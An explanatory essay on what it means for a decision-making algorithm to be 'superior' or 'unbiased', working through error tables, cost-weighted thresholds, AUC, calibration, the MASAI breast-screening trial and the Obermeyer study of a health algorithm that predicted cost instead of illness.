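# What "superior" and "unbiased" mean for a decision-making algorithm, and how the choice of objective decides the verdict

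## What it means to say an algorithm decides better or without bias

A decision-making algorithm is a fixed procedure, now usually a computer program, that turns recorded facts about a person into a decision or into advice for the person deciding. Courts use such programs to help decide whom to release before trial, hospitals to identify patients who may be developing sepsis, and schools to identify pupils who may drop out. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 estimate that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use risk assessment tools.

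People who favour decision-making algorithms tend to claim that they decide better than humans and without bias, or at least with less of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made both claims in a 2023 lecture, which the Blog of the American Philosophical Association published as *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms*. Discussing a study of bail decisions in New York, he said that the algorithm does much better than real judges "along every dimension that matters", and that it is less biased than they are and "not at all noisy" (noise being the scatter in how judges treat similar cases). He added that algorithms are usually "not spectacularly superior", because they do better across large populations but still cannot foresee the individual case.

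The wider public is more divided. In a survey reported by UPI (2023), 47% of Americans thought AI would do better than humans at evaluating all job applicants equally, yet 66% would not consider applying for a job if AI had a large part in the hiring. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views on use of AI in hiring* reports that more people expected AI to be worse than humans at spotting some workers' potential than expected it to be better. These answers are consistent, because a system can be good at treating everyone alike but poor at spotting talent.

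### From a prediction to a decision

Several steps lead from the facts in a defendant's file to a night in jail, and people who say "the algorithm decided" usually treat those steps as one.

Someone first picks a target, the outcome the system should predict, such as missing a court date. The developers then need labels, the recorded data that stand in for the target, in this case old court records of who failed to appear. The program finds patterns that connect those labels with other facts in the files, such as age or previous arrests, and gives each new defendant a score, the predicted probability of the target. Someone sets a threshold, and the program flags every defendant who scores above it. The judge must still choose an action. Liu and colleagues list four options: release without conditions, release with conditions such as supervision, money bail, and detention.

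When a phone checks whether a face belongs to its owner, each answer is right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that a forecast score, by contrast, can be checked only across many people. A score of 0.7 is accurate if about seven in ten of the people who receive it go on to do what was forecast, so one defendant who turns up on time doesn't refute it.

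Where to put the threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which prediction can't determine. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues that the question of fairness also belongs at this step, because only the rule for using a prediction can treat people fairly or unfairly. Predictions can also fail to change decisions or outcomes. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers had access to a tool that recommended a job programme for each jobseeker, but largely ignored it. An observational study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success.

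### The four-cell table

Suppose a court has 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 will miss their court date if released. System A flags 100 people, and 80 of those flags are correct. It therefore flags 20 people wrongly and fails to flag 120 who would miss their date.

| | Will miss court | Will appear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 120 (false negatives) | 780 (true negatives) | 900 |
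| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Every common measure of performance is a ratio of some of these cells. The definitions below follow Hardt and Recht's machine learning textbook, *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (2021).

| Measure | Definition | System A |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all defendants who miss court | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Accuracy | Share of all defendants whom the system sorts correctly | (80 + 780) / 1,000 = 86% |
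| True positive rate, or sensitivity | Of the people who miss court, the share whom the system flags | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| False positive rate | Of the people who appear, the share whom the system wrongly flags | 20 / 800 = 2.5% |
| Positive predictive value | Of the people whom the system flags, the share who miss court | 80 / 100 = 80% |

Four in five of System A's flags are right, but it misses three in five of the people it is meant to find. An advocate can truthfully cite the first figure and a critic the second. Both figures come from the same table, the first from the top row and the second from the left column.

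Sources don't all use these names for the same rates, so it helps to check the denominator. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, for instance, defines the false positive rate as the share of *flagged* people whom the system flags wrongly. For System A that would be 20 out of 100, or 20%, eight times the figure in the table. Hardt and Recht call this quantity the false discovery rate.

Real systems can look just as different from one measure to the next. Liu and colleagues report an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, a true positive rate of 33%, while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

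### Why superiority came to look like a settled fact

The claim that formulas beat people is much older than machine learning. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess compared a simple tally of 21 facts about each Illinois parolee with the forecasts of prison psychiatrists. The psychologist Paul Meehl turned such comparisons into a research question with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in which "clinical" judgements are made in an expert's head and "statistical" ones by a formula or table. About 20 studies existed by then, and the formula did at least as well in essentially all of them, according to Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Their own review counted 136 studies, of which 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about even and 8 favoured the human.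 *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, from 1979, presented evidence that even adding up the predictors with equal weights could beat clinical intuition. In the full report of the 136 studies, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, regardless of the task or the judges' experience. Because the results were so lopsided and each study fixed in advance what to predict, it seemed that counting correct predictions could settle which method was better.

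*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that the way Meehl set up the contest between human judgment and formulas all but guaranteed that the formulas would win. The question must have a short list of possible answers, the human and the formula must work from the same machine-readable data, and success is measured on average. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files and 30 of them will miss court. A forecaster who wants the most right answers should predict "will appear" for everyone, which gets 70 right. A judge who knows that 30 will be absent and tries to pick out those 30 can only guess, and on average will be right about 9 of the absentees and 49 of the others, or 58 in all.

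In general, let *q* be the share of people with a given file for whom the outcome occurs, and let *S(p, y)* be the mark for predicting *p* when the result is *y*, which is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The average mark for that file is *q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0)*. For a given *p*, this depends only on *q* and the marking scheme, so anyone who has counted *q* and knows the scheme can work out the best possible prediction. Recht calls this "metrical determinism". It assumes that the *q* of past cases still holds for new ones, and he stresses that in practice such rates quickly become outdated.

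A human could still beat the formula by knowing something that is missing from the file. Meehl gave the example of a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. He replied that one can also count how often such special insights turn out to be right. In most of Grove and Meehl's studies, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, yet people with extra data rarely beat it. Recht's argument explains why a formula should win on equal data, but it doesn't explain this result. The studies therefore show something real about human judgement as well as an artefact of the rules.

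### Completing the claim that an algorithm is superior

The claim "System A is superior" is incomplete until it specifies the outcome, the measure, the alternative, the population and the use. A complete version might be that, at predicting missed court dates, System A has a higher positive predictive value than a county's judges working without it, among people arrested there last year, when the court uses the flag to decide whom to remind of a hearing. That claim can be tested, and it could be true while a claim that differs in a single item is false. People often leave these items unstated, which is part of why Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, set out to catalogue the choices and assumptions behind prediction-based decisions.

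The outcome can vary with the law. Sunstein notes that some American jurisdictions base pretrial release on the risk of flight alone, while others also consider the risk of a new crime. System A addresses the whole legal question where only flight risk counts, but only part of it where the risk of crime counts too.

Burgess's parole study shows how much a verdict can depend on the measure. In Recht's account, when the first psychiatrist called a man likely to violate parole, he was right 30% of the time, while the second psychiatrist and the tally were each right 51% of the time. For men called unlikely to violate, the figures were 85% for the first psychiatrist, 80% for the second and 86% for the tally. The tally clearly beat the first psychiatrist on predicted violators but only tied with the second. Grove and Meehl describe the same study with three psychiatrists, who were slightly better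 than the tally at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the tally covered everyone. A reader who cares most about successes could fairly conclude from that version that the psychiatrists did better. Grove and Meehl also thought it fair to count ties in the formula's favor because it costs less, which is reasonable but adds cost as a second measure alongside accuracy.

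Whether an algorithm decides better depends on the alternative. For a bail algorithm, the obvious comparison is a judge's unaided discretion. Elsewhere it may be a set of crude rules. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without a predictive model. In housing assistance, that is often a list of priority categories that mixes health needs with local ties and older notions of who deserves help. They also point out that an agency might do more good by expanding a scarce resource than by predicting more precisely who should get it.

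A change of population can reverse the verdict on a system even if the system stays the same. Among the original 1,000 defendants, flagging nobody is correct for the 800 who appear, which gives an accuracy of 80%, compared with 86% for System A. If System A were used in a county where only 40 defendants in 1,000 miss court, and its true and false positive rates stayed the same, it would flag 16 of the 40 absentees and 24 of the 960 others. Its positive predictive value would fall from 80% to 40%. Its accuracy would rise to 95.2%, but flagging nobody would now be more accurate, at 96%. Population had a milder effect in one of the early studies that Grove and Meehl review, a 1943 comparison of college counsellors with a two-variable equation for predicting grades. The equation did significantly better than the counsellors for male students and about equally well for female students.

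Whether an algorithm decides better also depends on how its predictions are used. A false positive that triggers a text message does almost no harm, but one that leads to detention can make someone lose a job. The clinical-versus-statistical studies don't measure these effects because they compared only forecasts. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) points out that psychologists have compared only the risk assessments of clinicians and statistical predictors, which is not enough to show that requiring doctors to follow practice guidelines would lead to better treatment than letting them choose.

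### Unbiased by which standard

"Unbiased" also depends on a standard that the word doesn't specify. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, define bias as deviation from a standard, which may be statistical, moral, legal or something else. Their example is a self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only in Pittsburgh. The same car may show no bias relative to Pittsburgh's driving habits but surely shows some relative to the country's.

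System A flags 100 people when 200 will miss court, so the number of flags is too low by half as an estimate of the number of absentees. But the same 100 flags may have no systematic error as a list of people who are more likely than not to miss court. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* states the general rule that a measurement can be biased only insofar as it purports to measure something else. For example, a score on the SAT, the American college entrance test, is an unbiased measure of skill at taking the SAT, but people dispute whether it is biased when an admissions office treats it as a measure of promise.

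People who don't state their standard can seem to disagree when they don't, because the same system could be less biased by one standard and unfair by another. Sunstein calls the bail algorithm less biased than judges because judges make an error of prediction, giving the current charge more weight than it deserves as a sign of flight or crime. When the news site ProPublica argued in 2016 that COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, was unfair to Black defendants, it was comparing how often each racial group suffered false alarms.

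Some philosophers reject the idea that bias is deviation from a standard. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, sets out a "functional" account on which a bias is whatever leads a reasoner to one conclusion when the evidence fits many. Human vision, for example, works as if light comes from above. On this account, no system that learns from examples is unbiased, because it could not work without biases. Someone who accepts this can still claim that an algorithm is free of *harmful* bias, but they then need a standard for what counts as harm.

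A designer cannot always satisfy every standard at once. Danks and London consider a law that forbids using a fact that would improve the forecast. The system must then deviate from either the legal standard, by using the fact, or the statistical standard, by ignoring it.

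## Accuracy: how the choice of metric changes which system ranks first

Suppose another vendor offers the court System B, which flags 300 of the same 1,000 defendants. Of those 300, 160 will miss their court date. System B finds twice as many absentees as System A but raises seven times as many false alarms.

| | System A | System B | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 80 | 160 | 0 |
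| False positives | 20 | 140 | 0 |
| Misses | 120 | 40 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 17.5% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 80% | 53% | none |

System A beats System B on accuracy, false positive rate and positive predictive value, but has a lower true positive rate. Judged by accuracy, both systems also seem barely worth buying. System B finds 160 of the 200 absentees, but its accuracy is only two percentage points higher than that of a court that flags nobody, because its 140 false alarms offset most of that gain.

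### Putting a price on each kind of error

To choose between the two systems, the court has to decide how much worse one error is than the other. Let a false alarm have a weight of 1 and a miss a weight of *k*. System A's weighted error total is then 20 + 120*k* and System B's is 140 + 40*k*. These are equal when 80*k* = 120, so System B has the lower total when *k* exceeds 1.5.

The same sum works for the two rules that need no program at all. Flagging nobody costs 200*k*, and flagging everybody costs 800.

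| Cost of a miss, counted in false alarms | Cheapest rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Flag nobody |
| 0.25 to 1.5 | System A |
| 1.5 to 16.5 | System B |
| Above 16.5 | Flag everybody |

If a flag only triggers a text message, one missed hearing might easily be worth 20 needless texts. The court should then text everyone and buy neither program. If a flag leads to jail, a court that regards one needless detention as worse than four missed hearings should flag nobody. (Whether choosing *k* is a moral judgement is a dispute of its own.)

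### From a price to a threshold

The same reasoning gives the best threshold for a program that produces scores. Take a defendant whose probability of missing court is *p*, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging this defendant risks a false alarm, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *cost of a false positive*. Leaving the defendant alone risks a miss, so its expected cost is *p* × *cost of a miss*. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

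*p* > *cost of a false positive* / (*cost of a false positive* + *cost of a miss*).

If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for raising an alarm is 1/(1 + *k*). The threshold is 50% when the two errors are equally bad and 10% when a miss is nine times as bad.

Systems A and B could be one program run at two thresholds. Moving from A to B would then flag another 200 people, of whom 80, or 40%, will miss court. By the formula, people with a 40% risk are worth flagging once 1/(1 + *k*) drops below 0.4, which happens when *k* passes 1.5, the same tipping point as before.

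Correct decisions often bring a penalty or reward too. Hardt and Recht derive a more general rule that weighs each error by how much worse it is than the correct decision. A false alarm is compared with rightly leaving someone alone, and a miss with a correct flag. In their example, a wrong flag has a value of −100, a correct flag 1,000,000, and not flagging 0, whether or not the case is real. The best rule then flags anything with at least about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, even though nearly all its flags could be false alarms.

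Accuracy weighs both kinds of error equally, so ranking systems by accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by cost with *k* = 1, where System A costs 140 and System B costs 180. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state that accuracy equals one minus twice the average cost per person when each error costs one half. System A's average cost on that scale is 0.07, so its accuracy is 1 − 0.14, or 86%.

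The weights accuracy gives to different errors can look strange when stated explicitly. In criminal sentencing, as Flores and colleagues point out, accuracy equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. In prostate cancer screening, it implies that erectile dysfunction, a possible result of needless treatment, is half as bad as death. The figure is half because, in their accounting, a man whose cancer goes undetected at least avoids the harms of treatment. They also used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy was the most common metric at both a leading machine learning conference and one devoted to fairness and accountability, appearing in more than half of the relevant papers at each.

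### Ranking, calibration and the Brier score

Accuracy depends on the threshold, while other metrics measure the quality of the scores themselves. To show how these metrics differ, we can treat A and B as one program that sorts defendants into three bands, with 100 people scored at 80%, 200 at 40%, and 700 at about 6%. In each band, the score matches the share who will miss court. We can then compare the program with two spoiled versions of it, one that divides every score by 100 and one that gives everybody the base rate of 20%.

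| | Area under the curve | Calibrated? | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy at a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.84 | Yes | 0.10 | 86% |
| Scores divided by 100 | 0.84 | No | 0.20 | 80% |
| 20% for everybody | 0.50 | Yes | 0.16 | 80% |

The area under the curve, or AUC, is the area under a graph of the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defendant who fails to appear has a higher score than a randomly chosen one who appears, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing them all by 100 leaves it unchanged, even though the riskiest defendants' scores fall from 80% to 0.8%.

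AUC also doesn't account for how bad each type of error is, and it reduces a whole curve to one number. Hardt and Recht plot two curves with the same AUC. If the false positive rate has to stay under 10%, one reaches a true positive rate of 80% and the other only 50%.

A program is calibrated if the outcome occurs as often as its scores imply. The program in the third row of the table is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding whom to flag because it gives every defendant the same score.

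Conversely, a model can rank patients well but underestimate their risk. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a program that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women it had a high AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its scores implied.

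The Brier score is the average squared gap between the score and what happened, counting the outcome as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. For a person whose true probability is *q* and whose score is *p*, the expected gap is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The second term is the uncertainty that remains even when the score is right, and it shrinks as the program gets better at separating people. The Brier score therefore rewards both calibration and separation, which is why the original program does best on it. It also ranks the spoiled version that gives everybody 20% above the one with tiny scores, which is the reverse of their order under AUC.

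The Brier score does not take the court's own *k* into account. Flores and colleagues explain that the score equals the average cost of errors over every possible cost ratio, all weighted equally, if the user always picks the threshold that matches the ratio. The average therefore includes ratios that nobody in the field would defend, as medical statisticians had already complained. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, gives more weight to the extreme ratios.

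A system can improve on proper scores and get worse on accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues used a 10% threshold for ADNEX, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated. They then recalibrated its risk estimates to fit the new patients. Every strictly proper measure improved, but accuracy and most other summaries of correct classification became markedly worse. The original estimates had been too low, so recalibration pushed more women over the threshold. The program then caught more malignant tumours but also flagged more benign ones. Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, whereas the 10% threshold implies that missing a malignant tumour is nine times as bad as flagging a benign one.

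Flores and colleagues compared four models of breast cancer risk on the same data, and a different one ranked first on each of three metrics. Doctors can prescribe tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women whose risk is high enough, but the recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. A conventional statistical model that included breast density had the best AUC, at 0.606. A standard machine learning model had the best log loss, at 0.155. A version of that model adjusted for a 2% threshold had by far the worst log loss, at 0.193, and the worst Brier score. But it ranked first when the researchers averaged costs only over the thresholds doctors would use, from 1.66% to 3%. The ranking stayed the same when they shifted those limits moderately.

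### A trial with several possible winners

Medical researchers name a trial's primary outcome before the results come in, to guard against choosing whichever metric looks best afterward. The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI had a primary outcome named in advance, but its results still support several different claims of superiority.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two screening procedures between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard arm, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other arm, an AI program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious areas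 on the higher-risk images.

Radiologists made the final decision in both arms, and they recalled only 39% of the examinations that the program placed in its highest category. The trial therefore provides evidence about radiologists working with this program, but little about what the program could do alone.

The counts below come from Hernström and colleagues and from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a reprint of the journal's press release.

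| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which screening fails to detect and doctors diagnose between two screenings or within two years of a woman's last one. The trial's senior author, Kristina Lång, calls this rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality" in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*.

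Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI-supported arm and 1.76 in the standard arm. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading would not raise the rate by more than 20%. It did show this, because the interval's upper limit is 18%, but it did not show that AI-supported reading lowered the rate.

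News reports were less careful. ecancer announced a 12% reduction without mentioning that it was not statistically significant, and *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) referred to "significant decreases".

The evidence on sensitivity is stronger. Screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI-supported arm and 73.8% in the standard arm (p = 0.031). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both arms.

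A 2023 interim analysis found that radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower, and the full count later confirmed that figure. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the interim analysis covered 80,033 women and that the difference in cancers detected was not yet significant.

Whether the AI-supported arm was "superior" depends on who is judging. A health service that is short of radiologists has a good case for calling it superior, since it gets much the same protection against interval cancers for a little over half the reading. It can't yet claim that the change saves money. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes. A woman with a dangerous cancer was more likely to have it found at screening, which helps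 her if earlier treatment improves her outcome. For women without cancer, the risk of a false alarm hardly changed.

The cost formula also seems to favour the AI-supported arm, which had seven more false alarms but 11 fewer interval cancers. If we take those small differences at face value, the formula favours that arm whenever *k* exceeds about 0.64. Almost anyone would set *k* far higher than that in cancer screening.

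### What overdiagnosis would change

That calculation assumes that correct decisions do no harm, which isn't true of overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused the woman any trouble. The pathologist confirms that the cancer is real, so it enters the table as a true positive, yet the woman goes through treatment for no benefit.

Overdiagnosis would also inflate sensitivity. Doctors diagnosed 420 women with cancer in the AI-supported arm and 355 in the standard arm, although random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each. Some of the 65 extra diagnoses may be due to chance, and some are probably cancers that the standard procedure would find at a later screening. Others may be overdiagnoses. In the extreme case where all 65 are overdiagnoses, removing them would leave 355 cancers in the AI-supported arm, 273 of them found at screening.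 Sensitivity in that arm would then be 76.9%, and its lead would shrink from 6.7 percentage points to 3.1.

The extra cancers look more serious than that extreme case suggests. Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were invasive and the other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue. The lowest grade of ductal carcinoma in situ, the main in situ type, did not increase. Overdiagnosis is a particular worry for that grade. Screening found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the standard arm. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets this pattern as suggesting a genuine benefit.

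That is a reasonable reading, but the largest increase among the invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, where the count rose from 67 to 100. A tumour's grade also can't show what would have happened without treatment. Later screening rounds will be more informative, because if the AI-supported arm mostly found cancers early, the standard arm should gradually catch up in total diagnoses.

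### Working out the right metric for a fixed purpose

A statistician could reply that these examples mainly show people using the wrong metric. Once someone specifies the purpose, the right metric is often clear. Flores and colleagues settle much of the choice by asking whether each decision stands alone or there is a fixed number of places to fill, and whether the user knows the threshold or the number of places in advance.

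| | Known in advance | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Each decision stands alone | Net benefit (accuracy only if *k* is 1) | Brier score or log loss, limited to plausible cost ratios |
| Fixed number of places | Positive predictive value among those chosen | AUC |

The bottom left cell applies to a court with money to supervise exactly 100 defendants. The court can't act on all 300 of System B's flags, so the relevant measure is how many of its 100 places go to people who would otherwise miss court.

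Net benefit, in the top left cell, is the number of true positives minus *t*/(1 − *t*) times the number of false positives, all divided by the number of people, where *t* is the threshold. At a 10% threshold, a false positive counts for one ninth of a true positive. ADNEX correctly flagged 414 malignant tumours and wrongly flagged 164 benign ones at that threshold, so its net benefit was (414 − 164/9)/894, or 0.44. Performing advanced surgery on all 894 women would have scored (434 − 460/9)/894, or 0.43. ADNEX does better, but the gain at this threshold is much smaller than a reader might expect from an AUC of 0.91.

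Decision theory can also give reasons to reject a metric. Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 metrics by asking whether a model that predicts the true probabilities would get the best expected score, and whether the metric either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the costs of errors. Seventeen met both criteria. Only the F1 score, a popular average of positive predictive value and true positive rate that ignores true negatives, failed both.

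The reply is largely right, and it doesn't require an exact *k*. Van Calster and colleagues report that in discussions about ADNEX with clinicians from several countries, acceptable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which corresponds to values of *k* from 19 down to 1.5. If a court's judges disagreed that widely about missed hearings, none of them would have a reason to prefer System A to System B, though those with the highest values of *k* would want to flag everybody.

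The reply works less well when one system serves people with different purposes, as in breast screening. The health service, the women with dangerous cancers and the women at risk of needless treatment could each choose a suitable metric and still rank the two arms differently.

Specialists who share a decision theory also disagree about particular metrics. Van Calster and colleagues list AUC among the results that every study of a medical prediction model should report. Flores and colleagues object that, when each decision is independent of the others, AUC in effect makes the weight given to each error depend on the model's own scores. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Van Calster and colleagues use AUC to diagnose a model's weaknesses and say that no AUC value can show that a model is useful.

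Even a well-chosen metric measures performance only on a particular set of records. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that any conclusion beyond performance on that dataset and prediction problem needs further assumptions. If the labels are faulty, for instance, a high score shows only that the program predicts the labels. Using a prediction can also change the outcome it is meant to forecast. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment and still harm patients. If doctors withhold a treatment from people with poor predicted outcomes, those people may do badly because they weren't treated, and the model will look accurate.

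## The outcome a system is told to predict

A program can score best on every metric and still direct help or punishment to the wrong people if its labels record the wrong outcome.

Organisations usually start with an aim that no database records, such as hiring good employees, treating patients who need care or detaining dangerous defendants. Before developers can train a program, someone has to turn that aim into a measurable target. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst analysed this step in a 2016 paper on how automated decisions can discriminate unintentionally. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, explains that Barocas and Selbst distinguish the "target variable", which defines what the developers are looking for, from the "class labels", which divide its possible values into categories. A spam filter's class labels are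 "spam" and "not spam", and people roughly agree on which messages belong in each.

People agree much less about who is a good employee. A company could choose the people who sell the most, or the people who are rarely late. Zuiderveen Borgesius considers a case where poorer employees live further from work and get stuck in traffic more often. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, a program that looks for punctual employees will put them at a disadvantage, even if they do better work.

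A lawsuit from July 2026 concerns a similar choice. According to La Télé's *Meta accusé d'utiliser l'IA pour sélectionner les employés à licencier* (2026), 26 employees allege that Meta used AI systems to rank staff by performance and productivity when deciding whom to lay off, and that taking parental or medical leave lowered a person's rank. Meta replies that people, not AI, make its staffing decisions. If the employees are right, the ranking penalised people for producing less while on legal leave.

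### Wrong targets and bad labels

A target can be a poor version of the aim, and the labels can also record the target inaccurately. One way to tell these faults apart is to ask whether perfect records would fix the problem. If a company wants good work but predicts punctuality, more accurate attendance records won't help, because it has the wrong target. A company that wants to predict sales, but whose records often credit a sale to the wrong person, has bad labels, and better records would solve its problem.

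Some cases fit either description. In the 1980s a British medical school built a program to sort its applicants and trained it on earlier admission decisions. As Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts, the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. The school had the wrong target if it wanted to predict whom those selectors would admit, though its labels were accurate. If it wanted to predict who deserved a place, the target was right but the selectors' decisions were bad labels for it. The school could have chosen a different target, such as performance in final exams, or asked new assessors to mark the old applications again.

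### When a hospital program predicted cost instead of illness

In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These patients get extra primary care appointments and help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

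The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. They had each patient's score, the data used to calculate it, and later diagnoses, test results and bills. Outsiders rarely see all of this for a commercial product. For the scheme, the hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th.

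The program used the previous year's insurance claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs. It did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did this well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients' costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' costs averaged $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The program was therefore close to calibrated for cost within each group.

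The patients' health differed much more. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. At any given score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

Cost understated Black patients' illness because the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons: poorer patients can have trouble getting to appointments or taking time off work, some Black patients distrust the health system, and some doctors may treat Black patients differently. In one trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to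 a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped. Suppose, as an invented example, that hospitals spend $7,500 per chronic condition on white patients and $6,000 on Black patients, and the scheme admits everyone whose predicted cost is at least $30,000. Even with perfect forecasts, a white patient would qualify with four conditions, but a Black patient would need five. In general, if a group's spending per condition is *s* and the cost threshold is *T*, its members need *T*/*s* conditions to qualify, so the less hospitals spend on a group, the sicker its members have to be.

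### From 17.7% to 46.5%

The researchers ran a simulation to measure how the gap affected access to the scheme. They replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the share of Black patients among those automatically identified for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

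This figure is better understood as a measure of how large the gap was than as the share a fair program would have produced, which is how people often quote it. The simulation only swapped white patients for Black ones, so it never brought in sick white patients from below the threshold. It also used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, and no program could have that information in advance.

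A second experiment gives a better idea of what a hospital could achieve. The researchers trained three new programs on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. One program predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table shows how much of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients whom each program scored highest.

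| Trained to predict | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each program predicts its own target better than the others do, so comparing their accuracy won't settle which target to use. The differences in accuracy are also fairly small, while the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

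Predicting cost was an understandable choice, because the scheme was partly meant to save money and insurance claims record spending in detail. The Society of Actuaries also compared the ten most widely used programs by how well they predicted cost. But Obermeyer and colleagues point out that care management doesn't reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable cost therefore fits the scheme's purpose better than total cost, even for a manager who cares only about money.

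Illness is also a proxy. Ideally, a hospital would know how much each patient would benefit from the scheme, which depends on how they would do with and without it. Hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. If a nurse's phone call can't help some very sick patients, a program that predicts illness perfectly will still give some places to the wrong people.

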